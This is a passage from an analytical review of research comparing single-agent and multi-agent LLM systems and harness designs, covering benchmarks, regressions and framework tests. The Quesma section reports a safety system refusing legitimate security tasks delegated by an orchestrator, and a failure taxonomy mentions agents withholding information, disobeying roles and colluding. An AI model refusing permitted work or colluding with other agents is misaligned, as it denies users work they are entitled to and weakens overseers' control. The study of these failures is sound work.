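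Tran and Kiela also compared individual answers, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. Only the single agent was right on 124 of them, and only the sequential design was right on 72. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the sequential design's reasoning but was lost before the final answer, which is the kind of loss Yan warned about. In the other 101, the right answer never appeared in its reasoning. An intermediate fact may have been lost along the way, but Tran and Kiela mostly attribute these failures to the sequential design drifting from the question, as it considered about twice as many people, places and things.

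The best reply to the mathematical argument is that the inequality limits what an ideal reader could extract from a context, while a real model often overlooks facts in it, especially when the context is long or cluttered. A half-solved sudoku contains no more information than the original puzzle, since the starting numbers already determine every square, but it is much easier to finish. A good summary can help a model in the same way. The inequality also assumes that the message comes entirely from what the single agent already has. A subagent that searches the web adds new facts, so the inequality has little bearing on the research systems where Anthropic reported its largest gains.

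Tran and Kiela accepted the point about imperfect readers and tested it on MuSiQue, using Qwen3 with 1,000 tokens and damaging the model's thinking before it wrote its answer. When they replaced 30% of the words in the thinking with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 50% the two systems were close, and at 70% the sequential design was clearly better. Blanking out words gave a similar but weaker pattern. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the gap but did not put the sequential design ahead.

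This shows that a crossover exists, but not where it lies in ordinary use. Working systems don't scramble 70% of a model's thoughts, and a context full of old search results is a different kind of damage. The test may also have favoured the sequential design, because the researchers corrupted only the thinking and left the written messages between steps intact. A test with long, cluttered documents would better reflect the conditions in which people use subagents.

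Cognition has since revised its position. In April 2026, ten months after the original post, Yan described several multi-agent designs that the company now runs for customers. According to gu-log's *context-engineering*, these designs follow a narrower rule that only one agent makes changes while the others advise. In one design, a second agent reviews the first one's code. In another, the working agent consults a strong model from a different company. In the third, a manager agent divides a large job among other agents, and ZenML describes such systems handling tasks that last a week.

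The single-writer rule keeps Yan's main point, since agents that only advise cannot make conflicting changes. But the reviewer starts without the record of how the first agent reached its solution, which goes against the advice to share everything. This makes sense for checking, because a reviewer that has absorbed the first agent's reasoning is more likely to repeat its mistakes. Cognition says its reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed code change, 58% of them severe. That figure cannot show how much the second agent adds without a count of the bugs the first agent would find by rereading its own work.

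### Rules written before the task

A harness can also hinder a single agent. Its developer decides which tools the model gets, how long a command may run and when to shorten the conversation. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freehand* that these decisions, made before the model has seen the task, help a weak model but hold back a strong one. The paper's subtitle refers to the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computation tend, over time, to outperform methods with built-in human knowledge.

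Freehand, a harness developed at Microsoft Research and three Chinese universities, is designed to remove as many presets as possible. It gives the model a command line, an editable file containing its own history, and a meter that shows tokens, cost and elapsed time after each turn. The model sets the time limit for each command and selects what to delete from its history. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* that Freehand's fixed instructions take up about 350 tokens, compared with about 8,500 for Claude Code and 15,100 for Codex. Over 50 calls, these instructions would add about 17,500 input tokens for Freehand and 755,000 for Codex, although caching makes the repeated tokens much cheaper.

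Zeng and colleagues compared Freehand with the harness that each model's own developer supplies, using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. The five benchmarks covered command-line work, scientific computing, research and engineering, desktop control, and office automation. Freehand scored higher in all 11 model-benchmark combinations they tested, by 5.1 points on average, and cost an average of $3.23 per task, compared with $6.70 for the developers' harnesses. If the harnesses were equally good, Freehand would win all 11 about once in 2,000 times, but that figure assumes the combinations are independent, and they share models and tasks.

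The margin was widest on the desktop benchmark, OSWorld 2.1, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2% in Freehand, at $3.96 per task, and 68.3% in Codex, at $14.94. OpenAI built Codex mainly for programming rather than desktop control. But costs also vary widely within programming. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reports that costs differed by up to a factor of three between harnesses running the same model.

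Zeng and colleagues put Codex's instructions and tools back into Freehand to find out which part of the design mattered. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хватит командовать нейросетями. Microsoft почти вдвое сократила расходы на работу ИИ* that the score on the research and engineering tasks fell from 67.5% to 63.7% and the average cost rose by 68%. That benchmark has 105 tasks, so the drop in score amounts to about four tasks, and the increase in cost is a much stronger result. Taking away the model's control over its own memory affected accuracy much less.

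One long calculation shows how a single preset time limit can waste money. The minimal harness mini-SWE-agent limited each command to 30 seconds, so the model had to check on the running program 334 times, and the attempt cost $70.77. In Freehand, the model set a limit of up to 24 minutes for a single command and finished for $2.28. This case is extreme and doesn't indicate the usual saving. But mini-SWE-agent is a very small harness, so even a harness with few tools can have rules that don't suit the task.

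Freehand is still a harness, with a loop, a tool and a memory, so its results favour a simple harness over an elaborate one but do not show whether a bare model would do as well. The results are also averages, so they do not measure consistency. Zeng and colleagues designed the system they were testing, although they have published the code.

Their own results also limit the claim, because the developers' harnesses did better with less capable models. A secondary account, alokrm's *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (2026), puts that margin at 5 to 7 points. *Harness-Zero* (2026) found much larger gains for weaker models from a harness optimised for the benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 33% in mini-SWE-agent and 58% in the optimised harness, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B went from 16% to 48%. The optimised harness was adapted to that kind of task, which suggests that decisions made in advance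 can work well when the developer knows which tasks to expect.

A small independent test supported only part of the Freehand paper. In *The harness that decides least wins*, Alfred and Bob (2026) built two harnesses at Workloft, one with a required workflow and a 20-second command limit, and one modelled on Freehand. They gave eight small tasks to Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, twice in each harness, for a total of 64 runs. They included one task, a 35-second build, to expose the effect of the time limit. The models passed it in one of four attempts in the harness with the required workflow, and in all four in the harness modelled on Freehand.

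On the other seven tasks, both harnesses passed everything, and the minimal one was 13% to 17% cheaper. Haiku, the smaller model, also did better with less structure, so Alfred and Bob did not reproduce the reversal for weaker models. They suspect their tasks were too easy for the extra structure to matter. Two runs per task were also too few to detect a modest difference in reliability.

Defenders of harnesses can argue that only some of the rules will become obsolete. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) separates parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed step-by-step instructions, from parts that manage context or divide up roles. Parts that compensate for weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but the others may still be needed, because a task longer than the context window will require some harness however capable the model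 is. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this distinction, since a very strong model still did far better when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests.

Some presets also exist to limit damage. alokrm notes that Freehand has no sandbox by default, so nothing isolates the model's commands from the rest of the computer. A rule that stops an agent from deleting a database will not raise its benchmark score, and may lower it slightly by blocking some legitimate commands. Someone who cares about how severe failures are could still want the rule, and the comparison of scores and costs gives no reason to drop it.

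### Cheap alternatives left out

The older complaint is that researchers compared agents with the wrong baseline. *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues, reran three prominent agent designs on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. LDB steps through the program with a debugger, Reflexion has the model criticise its failed attempts, and LATS searches a tree of possible solutions.

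The researchers added three simple alternatives. One asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests in the problem description. Another, called warming, also raised the temperature with each attempt, which made the output more random. A third began with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming with GPT-4 was about as accurate as the best of the agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with any of these three strategies. The published gains over a single GPT-4 call therefore came mostly from making several attempts, not from the debugger, the self-criticism or the tree search.

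*Agentless*, which Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues published the same year, extended the point to real software repairs. Its fixed pipeline narrows the search from files to functions to lines, generates several candidate patches, and uses tests to choose one. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues, Agentless fixed 96, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. That was more than any open-source agent had fixed at the time, and OpenAI later used the pipeline to demonstrate its own models' coding ability.

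Both papers show that elaborate agents were not worth their cost in 2024, but neither supports using the bare model. Retrying until the tests pass is a small harness, and it works because HumanEval supplies the tests. Without a reliable check, there is no way to tell when to stop retrying. Agentless calls the model many times and checks its output, so an advocate of orchestration could reasonably claim it as a success.

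Agentless also seems to conflict with Freehand. Its developers fixed the order of every step in advance, which Zeng and colleagues say holds a strong model back. The most likely explanation is that models improved. In 2024 they often lost track of the task when they had to choose their own next step, and a fixed sequence prevented that. By 2026 the usual simple baseline on SWE-bench was mini-SWE-agent, which leaves the order of steps to the model. Because the baseline changes as models improve, a harness that beat it one year may lose to it the next.

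Researchers now include simple baselines more often, though Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that papers on multi-agent systems often still omit them. Few of the newer comparisons repeat the same task enough times to measure reliability. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes one that does, in which the software developer Naresh Jain had coding agents build the same web service ten times with an extra harness and ten times without it. The harness supplied machine-readable specifications, worked examples of failures and instructions for checking the work. A separate program then ran 178 acceptance tests that the agents had never seen. Even the agents without the harness had tools and ran in a loop, so the experiment tested the effect of added structure and did not include a bare model.

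With GPT-6 Sol, all ten runs passed every test both with and without the harness. The harness raised the cost of an attempt from about $0.41 to $2.68 and used 10.5 times as many tokens. For this task and model, the critics look right. But a system that succeeds 74% of the time would pass ten runs in a row about one time in twenty, so the harness could have prevented rare failures that ten runs were too few to show. With a cheaper model, however, the harness raised the number of successful runs from three in ten to all ten, and each success cost less than an attempt by GPT-6 Sol without the harness.

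## The case that it depends on the task

Anthropic's multi-agent system did well on broad searches, while the ones Tran and Kiela built did worse than a single agent on questions that require chaining several facts together. Some researchers think both results are right, because extra agents help with some tasks and hurt with others. Their main evidence is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), a study from Google and MIT that now covers 260 configurations. Each configuration combines one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one of five layouts and one of six benchmarks. Ten combinations are missing because Anthropic retired one of the models during the study.

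### Five layouts on six benchmarks

In the single-agent layout, one model works in a loop with tools for up to ten iterations. In the independent layout, three agents attempt the task without communicating, and the harness joins their outputs without a vote or a comparison. In the centralized layout, an orchestrator assigns work to three subagents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds. In the decentralized layout, three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach a consensus. The hybrid layout has an orchestrator but also lets the subagents send each other some messages.

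The single agent has the same tools as the teams, and Kim and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks on which a bare model does poorly. The study therefore compares one agent with several and cannot show whether either is better than a bare model.

Kim and colleagues gave every layout the same task prompts and tools. They also tried to equalise computation, and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for all five layouts. That match looks incomplete, because the single agent and the centralized team had almost the same average success rate (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The team must therefore have used about three times as many tokens. The iteration limits also differed. Three subagents with three iterations each over five rounds could take 45 steps, while the single agent could take ten.

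The table shows the average success rate on each benchmark for the single agent and for the best and worst multi-agent layouts. Percentages in brackets are relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Best multi-agent layout | Worst multi-agent layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55% (+57%) |
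| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21% (−35%) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56% (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralized, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
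| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The relative change averaged −0.3% across all the benchmarks and multi-agent layouts, but there were large effects in both directions. Financial analysis improved by 28 percentage points, while planning fell by between 22 and 40 points. The 9.2% relative gain on web research was only about three points. Differences on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are the least certain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

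### Why splitting the work helps or hurts

Kim and colleagues read transcripts of the runs to explain the results. A question about a company merger might need news about regulators, the company's official filings and an estimate of the merger's effect on operations. A single agent researched these topics one after another and often did not get far enough with any of them. In the centralized layout, three subagents each took one topic and the orchestrator combined their findings. The topics hardly depend on each other, so the subagents lost little by working separately. Anthropic's search for the board members of many companies can also be split into largely independent parts.

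The single agent's limit of ten iterations may also have contributed to the 28-point gap. A financial question takes a human expert 15 to 30 minutes, and an agent that runs out of steps will look as if it lacked breadth. A single agent with 45 steps might have narrowed the gap, but Kim and colleagues did not test one.

Planning in PlanCraft works differently. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite in the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs didn't need separate agents, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents used their limited tokens on messages instead of on the plan. Each action also changes which actions are possible next, so an agent working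 from a summary may plan for a situation that no longer exists.

Web research falls between the two. Several agents can follow different leads, which may be why debate helped a little. But Kim and colleagues found that the agents' messages did little to reduce uncertainty about the answer, because one agent often cannot tell whether a page found by another is reliable. Agents that never communicated did much worse than a single agent.

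These explanations are plausible, but Kim and colleagues developed them after seeing the results. They gave each benchmark a complexity score, but Finance-Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) scored almost the same. They concluded that the gains depend on whether a task divides into independent parts, but they never measured this separately. The complexity score could not have settled the question anyway, because one of its three components is how much performance fell when they added agents. A better test would have people rate how divisible each task is before any agent attempts it, then check whether the ratings predict the gains.

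The same task can also give different results with different teams. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested agent teams of increasing size on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini improved by 15.2% in relative terms when a small team replaced the single agent, but by only 3.0% on a score weighted by tests. A medium-sized team did better still, but the largest did worse than the small one, mainly because its runs timed out. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5-mini solved 30% of its Terminal-Bench tasks alone, 15% with an orchestrator and 45% with independent agents. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 tasks, but they suggest that knowing the task is not enough to choose a team layout.

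### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known claim is that extra agents stop paying once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. Kim and colleagues derived this figure from a regression, an equation that predicts the success rate of each configuration from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of communication. Leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents in this equation is proportional to

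0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that point, more agents should help, and above it they should hurt.

The location of the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were right, the threshold could lie from 0.3 standard deviations below the average score to 0.7 above it.

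It is also unclear whether there is a threshold. The second number, −0.236, means that extra agents become less useful as the single agent improves. Its p-value (the probability of an effect at least this large appearing by chance if there were no real effect) is 0.004 when the calculation treats all 260 configurations as independent. But configurations on the same benchmark share the same tasks, so there are only six groups of data. After Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value rose to 0.105, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

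They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the single agent's score on its own remains a significant predictor after the correction. But its sign is positive, which means that a team tends to do well where a single agent does well. This is unsurprising and does not show that adding agents stops helping.

Kim and colleagues also tested the threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. It correctly predicted whether a team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. For each combination, they used the highest-scoring of the four multi-agent layouts. That makes a gain more likely, since the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single noisy score by luck. In three of the nine combinations below the threshold, the best team won by just one task out of 20. If the four layouts' average score is used instead, the threshold predicts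 13 of the 16 combinations correctly, and only three of the six Terminal-Bench combinations below it show a gain.

Even 13 out of 16 may partly reflect a statistical artefact. Suppose a single agent and a team each solve half of all tasks in the long run. If the team solves ten tasks in a sample of 20, it will appear to gain ten percentage points when the single agent solves eight by bad luck, and to lose ten when the single agent solves 12 by good luck. Over many samples, the team would seem to help when the single agent scored below 50% and to hurt when it scored above, even though the two are equally good. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, show that this pattern of smaller gains at higher baselines appears by construction whenever researchers compare a gain with the baseline used to calculate it.

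Sajjadi Mohammadabadi raises two further problems. The first is that success rates cannot exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink as the baseline rises. The improvement on financial analysis, from 34.9% to 63.1%, multiplied the odds of success by about 3.2. The same increase in odds would raise a single agent's score from 90% to only 97%. This ceiling can make gains look smaller but cannot turn them into losses, so it does not explain the results on PlanCraft. The second is that high and low baselines usually come from different benchmarks. PlanCraft has a high baseline and also requires steps in a fixed order, and the effects of these two features cannot be fully separated with the available data.

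Yang and Shi tested whether the rule holds outside the original benchmarks, using customer service tasks. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations in which agents dealt with airline, retail and telecom customers. The single agent was the benchmark's standard agent. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made the bookings and changes, and a policy adviser looked up the company's rules.

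In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower than the single agent on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44. It lost in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and customer type that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the threshold predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

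Part of this loss may come from flaws in how the team was built. The orchestrator never saw the technical descriptions of the tools, and the database agent made only about a quarter of the changes it was ordered to make exactly as instructed. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. Their results are good evidence against using the 45% figure to justify an untested team, but weaker evidence about what a well-built team could do. Yang and Shi also could not tell whether the team's disadvantage grows as models improve.

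The journal version of the original study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), now describes the threshold as a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Even that may be too strong, since the single agent averaged 62.9% on Workbench, well above the threshold, and the decentralized team still did slightly better.

### How errors spread between agents

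The other widely repeated claim is that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while central checking limits this to 4.4. The suggested explanation is that an orchestrator can compare its subagents' findings and reject a mistake, while the independent layout copies each agent's mistakes into the final output.

Kim and colleagues estimated the figures from the text of the runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Independent agents could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers as the single agent, because the single agent already failed on about 53% of tasks. The ratio of whole-task failure rates between teams and single agents was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The single agent's amplification is 1 by definition, so even the centralized layout's 4.4 is a disadvantage on this measure.

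The 17.2 figure also comes from an unusually weak way of combining independent attempts. Unlike self-consistency, the independent layout has no vote to remove an error that only one agent makes. Its poor results are a reason to combine answers carefully, but they don't show that separate attempts are useless.

In the regression, error amplification does not significantly predict performance by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its combination with the single agent's score remains significant after the correction for shared benchmarks (p = 0.030), which suggests that layouts with more amplification lose more on tasks that a single agent handles well. But Kim and colleagues used one amplification ratio per layout for all six benchmarks (17.2 for the independent layout, for example), so the regression cannot separate the effect of amplified errors from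 the effects of the layout's other features.

Their classification of individual errors is more useful. In the single agent's runs, between 15.8% and 25.2% involved forgetting or leaving out earlier information. The orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. Teams also introduced failures that a single agent cannot have, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These were rare in the centralized layout (1.8%) but more common in the hybrid one (12.4%), where agents received messages from both the orchestrator and each other.

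### Choosing a layout in advance

If the right layout depends on the task, a developer needs a way to choose one without testing them all. Kim and colleagues offer their regression for this purpose, but it explained only about 37% of the variance in success rates on configurations that were not used to fit it.

The measures of coordination added little to that 37%. A much simpler equation, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The number of tools also differs on each of the six benchmarks, from 2 on Terminal-Bench to 16 on Workbench, so it partly identifies the benchmark. This makes it hard to tell whether tasks with many tools suit teams less or whether Workbench is unusual in some other way. Of the four versions that Kim and colleagues compared, the full equation scored worst on AIC, a standard measure that penalises unnecessary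 complexity.

They also report that the equation correctly predicted the best of the five layouts for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a version that used only the model's ability. This is evidence that layouts keep roughly the same ranking when a different model does the same kind of work. Someone with a new financial question could reasonably start with the centralized layout.

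The 87% figure doesn't show that the equation can choose a layout for a new kind of task, because the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as those used to fit it. Google's blog post about an earlier version of the study, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* by Kim and Liu (2026), nevertheless says the 87% applies to "unseen tasks". When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark and used the equation to predict its success rates, it predicted them poorly. They also didn't compare the equation with a simple lookup table that recommends whichever layout worked best for other models on the same benchmark. Such a table might do nearly as well, given how consistently teams won on Finance-Agent and lost on PlanCraft.

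The equation also gave poor recommendations for newer models. Kim and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, one of the original benchmarks. It recommended the hybrid layout for all three and predicted a success rate of 56%. The actual rates were 39%, 44% and 40%, and a centralized or decentralized team did better in every case. For GPT-5.2, the hybrid layout also did worse than a single agent, which scored 45%.

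### Failures that come from working in a team

Developers cannot learn what to fix from success rates alone. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. System design problems include agents disobeying the task's requirements or their assigned role. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information, ignoring what another agent said and failing to ask for clarification. Verification problems include skipping a check or doing it incorrectly.

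Suppose one agent writes a program that reads dates in the American format, and another discovers that the input uses the European format, but the program is never corrected. If the second agent never mentioned the format, a required field in its report might fix the problem. If the first agent ignored the message, the developer might need to add a test that fails on the wrong format. If a reviewer approved the program without running it, the review step needs changing. A better model might avoid any of these errors, but developers can use the taxonomy to find repairs that do not require one.

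The taxonomy can't establish that teams are less reliable than single agents, because it counts failures only in multi-agent runs, and a single agent can also disobey instructions or skip a check. It does help explain why layouts fail differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to agents that estimate the probability of future events. In one case, agents that criticised each other's estimates abandoned a correct minority view. In another, a pipeline produced a confident estimate because no later stage checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These individual cases illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

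The failures also depend on how much the agents share. Cemri and colleagues studied teams whose agents shared an orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends their approach to agents that keep private information, and adds failures with no equivalent in the earlier list, such as collusion.

In 2026, the software company Quesma found a more surprising failure when it connected four Claude models inside Claude Code and ran them on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each. Claude Fable 5 planned and delegated, Claude Opus 5 edited files and ran commands, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the work, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gathered information. The subagents could not see the main conversation, so Fable 5 had to write each of them a self-contained brief.

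Three of the tasks involved legitimate security work: finding a leaked secret, blocking malicious code in a web page and recovering a password. Every time Fable 5 delegated one of them to Opus 5, Claude Code's safety system refused the request. When Quesma gave the same tasks directly to Opus 5 in an ordinary Claude Code session, it solved them in all six attempts. The older Opus 4.8 met the same refusals when another agent delegated the work, so greater caution in the newer model does not fully explain them.

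Quesma suspects that the short briefs left out context that would have made the requests look harmless, which would be an example of the information loss that critics of multi-agent systems describe. The experiment does not prove this, but sending Opus 5 the full original task through the orchestrator would be a simple test. The direct runs show that Opus 5 could do the work, so the failures came from the orchestrated setup. The direct session was still an agent with tools, so this was another comparison between harnesses.

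Overall, the team succeeded in 78% of attempts and came seventh on the leaderboard. It cost $1,178, about twice as much as the first-placed entry. The other entries used single models, but not necessarily the ones in the team, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of delegation.

The orchestrator could choose whether to request a review. It requested one in 76% of attempts, and 91% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 43% of the rest. Quesma concludes that reviews should be compulsory, but also notes that the orchestrator requested one only when it judged the work to be finished. Attempts that were already going badly would therefore tend to end without a review, and requiring one might not have made them succeed.

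The figures for handovers have a similar problem. Attempts with three to five handovers succeeded 90% of the time, at $2.41 each, while those with six or more succeeded 50% of the time, at $9.51 each. Quesma recommends a cap on handovers, but a hard task can cause both failure and repeated delegation, so stopping after five might only make the failures cheaper. Running the same tasks with and without the cap would show whether it also prevents failures.

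In five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the team solved only about 60% of the tasks every time and another 28 on some attempts but not others. Quesma did not repeat the whole benchmark with Opus 5 alone, so it is unclear whether the team made the results more or less consistent.

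## Do role-based, hierarchical, modular and graph-based frameworks differ?

Kim and colleagues built their five layouts themselves, but most developers choose among ready-made frameworks that organise agents in different ways. Rasheed and colleagues sorted 22 of these frameworks into five types and ran them all on the same model. Architecture type made almost no difference to accuracy. Some frameworks did very badly, mostly for reasons that have little to do with their type. Several of the study's figures are inconsistent.

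### Twenty-two frameworks on one model

Rasheed and colleagues searched 1,200 GitHub repositories and picked 22 of the most popular and actively developed frameworks. In each one they set up the same two agents with the same prompts, both running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One agent worked through the question step by step and proposed an answer, and the other checked and refined it. The agents could search the web, and responses were limited to 1,200 tokens on two benchmarks and 1,024 on the third.

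The table gives each framework's accuracy averaged over three benchmarks. BBH contains 27 kinds of reasoning puzzle, GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and ARC contains multiple-choice school science questions. This ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI-3.

| Architecture | Frameworks | In the main group | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4 | 3, at 74.8–75.3% | TaskWeaver 13.5% |
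| Role-based | 13 | 8, at 75.0–75.9% | CrewAI 71.1%, AutoGen 39.9%, PraisonAI 37.2%, Agency-Swarm 33.2%, Camel unfinished |
| Hierarchical | 2 | 1, at 75.1% | MetaGPT 54.8% |
| Modular | 2 | None | Mastra and Upsonic unfinished |
| Graph-based | 1 | 1, at 74.6% | None |

Thirteen frameworks scored within 1.4 points of each other. (The paper's stated count is twelve, but its list has thirteen.) Most took four to six seconds and cost between 0.14 and 0.18 cents per question.

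This similarity was likely because every framework, including those classed as single-agent, ran the same two agents with the same prompts. Google's Agent Development Kit had no hierarchy to manage, and LangGraph had almost no graph to follow. The result shows that different libraries get the same answers when they pass the same messages to the same model, which is useful to a developer hoping to improve accuracy by changing library. But it is little evidence about whether a hierarchy and a graph would do equally well on a task that needs one of them.

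### How the outliers failed

Camel did poorly because its memory kept assembling a record too large for the model's context window. It then shortened the record or split it into chunks and called the model again. Each round used more calls and tokens but produced little or no answer. Rasheed and colleagues stopped the BBH run after almost 267 hours, and the GSM8K run failed to finish in 73 hours. Camel completed only ARC, where it got 8.75% right.

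Upsonic tries to extract an answer in a set format from the model's response. When extraction failed, it called the model again, each time adding the earlier prompts, outputs and instructions to the new prompt. The total text sent therefore grew much faster than the number of calls, as it does in any long agent run. Upsonic cost $1,434 in one day before the researchers stopped it. Their evaluation software limited retries of failed requests, but that limit apparently did not apply to the retries inside Upsonic.

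In AutoGen and Mastra, the agents kept exchanging messages because nothing told them when to stop. Every reply lengthened the next prompt without improving the answer, and both frameworks used up the researchers' quota of model calls. Mastra never produced a valid BBH result. AutoGen scored 90.9% on ARC but only 24.1% on BBH and under 5% on GSM8K. If unanswered questions counted as wrong, the two low scores may mostly reflect when the quota ran out. However, the paper lists all three AutoGen benchmarks as complete.

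Four other frameworks did badly, with no detailed explanation in the paper. MetaGPT scored 91.6% on ARC and 72.8% on BBH, but 0% on GSM8K. A model with the first two scores should solve at least some grade-school math problems, so MetaGPT's answers were probably lost or misread before they were scored. TaskWeaver took only one or two seconds per question, less than half the usual time, which suggests that its runs ended early.

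These failures were expensive. Of the $3,154 total, the runs with itemised costs account for about $580 and Upsonic for $1,434. Most of the remaining $1,140 or so presumably went on other abandoned runs.

A bare model call cannot fail in these ways because it ends after one response. But a developer can prevent most of these failures by capping retries, clearing the memory between tasks and setting a rule for when a conversation ends, so they are poor evidence against role-based or modular designs in general. Eight role-based frameworks ran the same two agents without trouble.

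### The 44% on GSM8K

Rasheed and colleagues conclude that agent designs "inherit rather than overcome the base model's weaknesses" in multi-step calculation, because even the best frameworks scored only about 44% on GSM8K. They did not measure GPT-5.2's score without a framework, so their results do not support this conclusion.

Results from other models make such a weakness unlikely. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) gave GSM8K problems to ten models directly, without asking for a plan first. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5.2, got 94.2% right, and the newer GPT-5.6-Luna got 96.5%. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, got 65.6%.

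The 44% scores are also suspiciously uniform. All thirteen frameworks in the main group scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, and no other framework scored higher. The reported token totals imply about 7,470 problems, so the best and worst of the thirteen differ by about 27 problems. The same frameworks differ by about two points on BBH and three on ARC. The spread is smallest on this benchmark, even though chance variation is usually largest when scores are near 50%.

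A shared fault in the test would explain this better than a weakness in the model. The fault could be in the prompt, the limit on response length or the program that reads the final number. If that program failed to recognise some forms of the right answer, it would reject correct answers to many of the same problems for every framework. This is an inference, but the per-task logs that Rasheed and colleagues released should make it possible to check whether the rejected answers were wrong. The number of problems also matches GSM8K's training set, not the 1,319-problem test set that Orogat and colleagues used. Developers often train models on the training set, which makes it even harder to attribute such a low score to the model.

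If the 44% is an artefact, the averages near 75% are too low for all thirteen frameworks. The finding that they perform alike would still hold, because the BBH and ARC results show it too, but the conclusion about mathematics would not.

### Other errors in the study

The paper reports statistically significant variation among role-based frameworks, but its test compared the three benchmarks, not the frameworks. The test was an analysis of variance, which checks whether several groups have different averages. The reported degrees of freedom (the number of groups minus one) are two, whereas a comparison of twelve frameworks would have eleven. The role-based frameworks' raw scores do vary widely, but the test shows only that scores differed between benchmarks.

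The study's measure of consistency is also misleading. It records how close a framework's scores on the three benchmarks are to each other, not whether the framework gives the same outcome when someone repeats a task. Agency-Swarm ranks first for consistency with an average accuracy of 33%, and a framework that got every question wrong would show no deviation. Rasheed and colleagues do warn that a consistent framework need not be a good one.

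They could have measured that, since they report running each task three times and averaging the results. But they don't report how much the results varied between runs, and the total of 685,443 model requests seems too low for three runs. Two requests for each of the 16,495 tasks, across the 19 frameworks that finished, would already come to about 627,000.

Several other numbers are wrong or doubtful. The abstract presents LangGraph's scores as the averages for all the frameworks that finished. The true averages are 74.6% on BBH, 35.5% on GSM8K and 83.9% on ARC. Upsonic's GSM8K score appears as 43.29%, but its overall average fits 3.29%.

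Upsonic's bill also implies a price of $300 per million tokens, compared with about $1.80 for most frameworks. The paper reports that Upsonic used 4.78 million tokens, but the correct figure is probably 4.78 billion. The price would then be $0.30 per million, close to the study's overall average of $0.29. Caching could explain such a low price.

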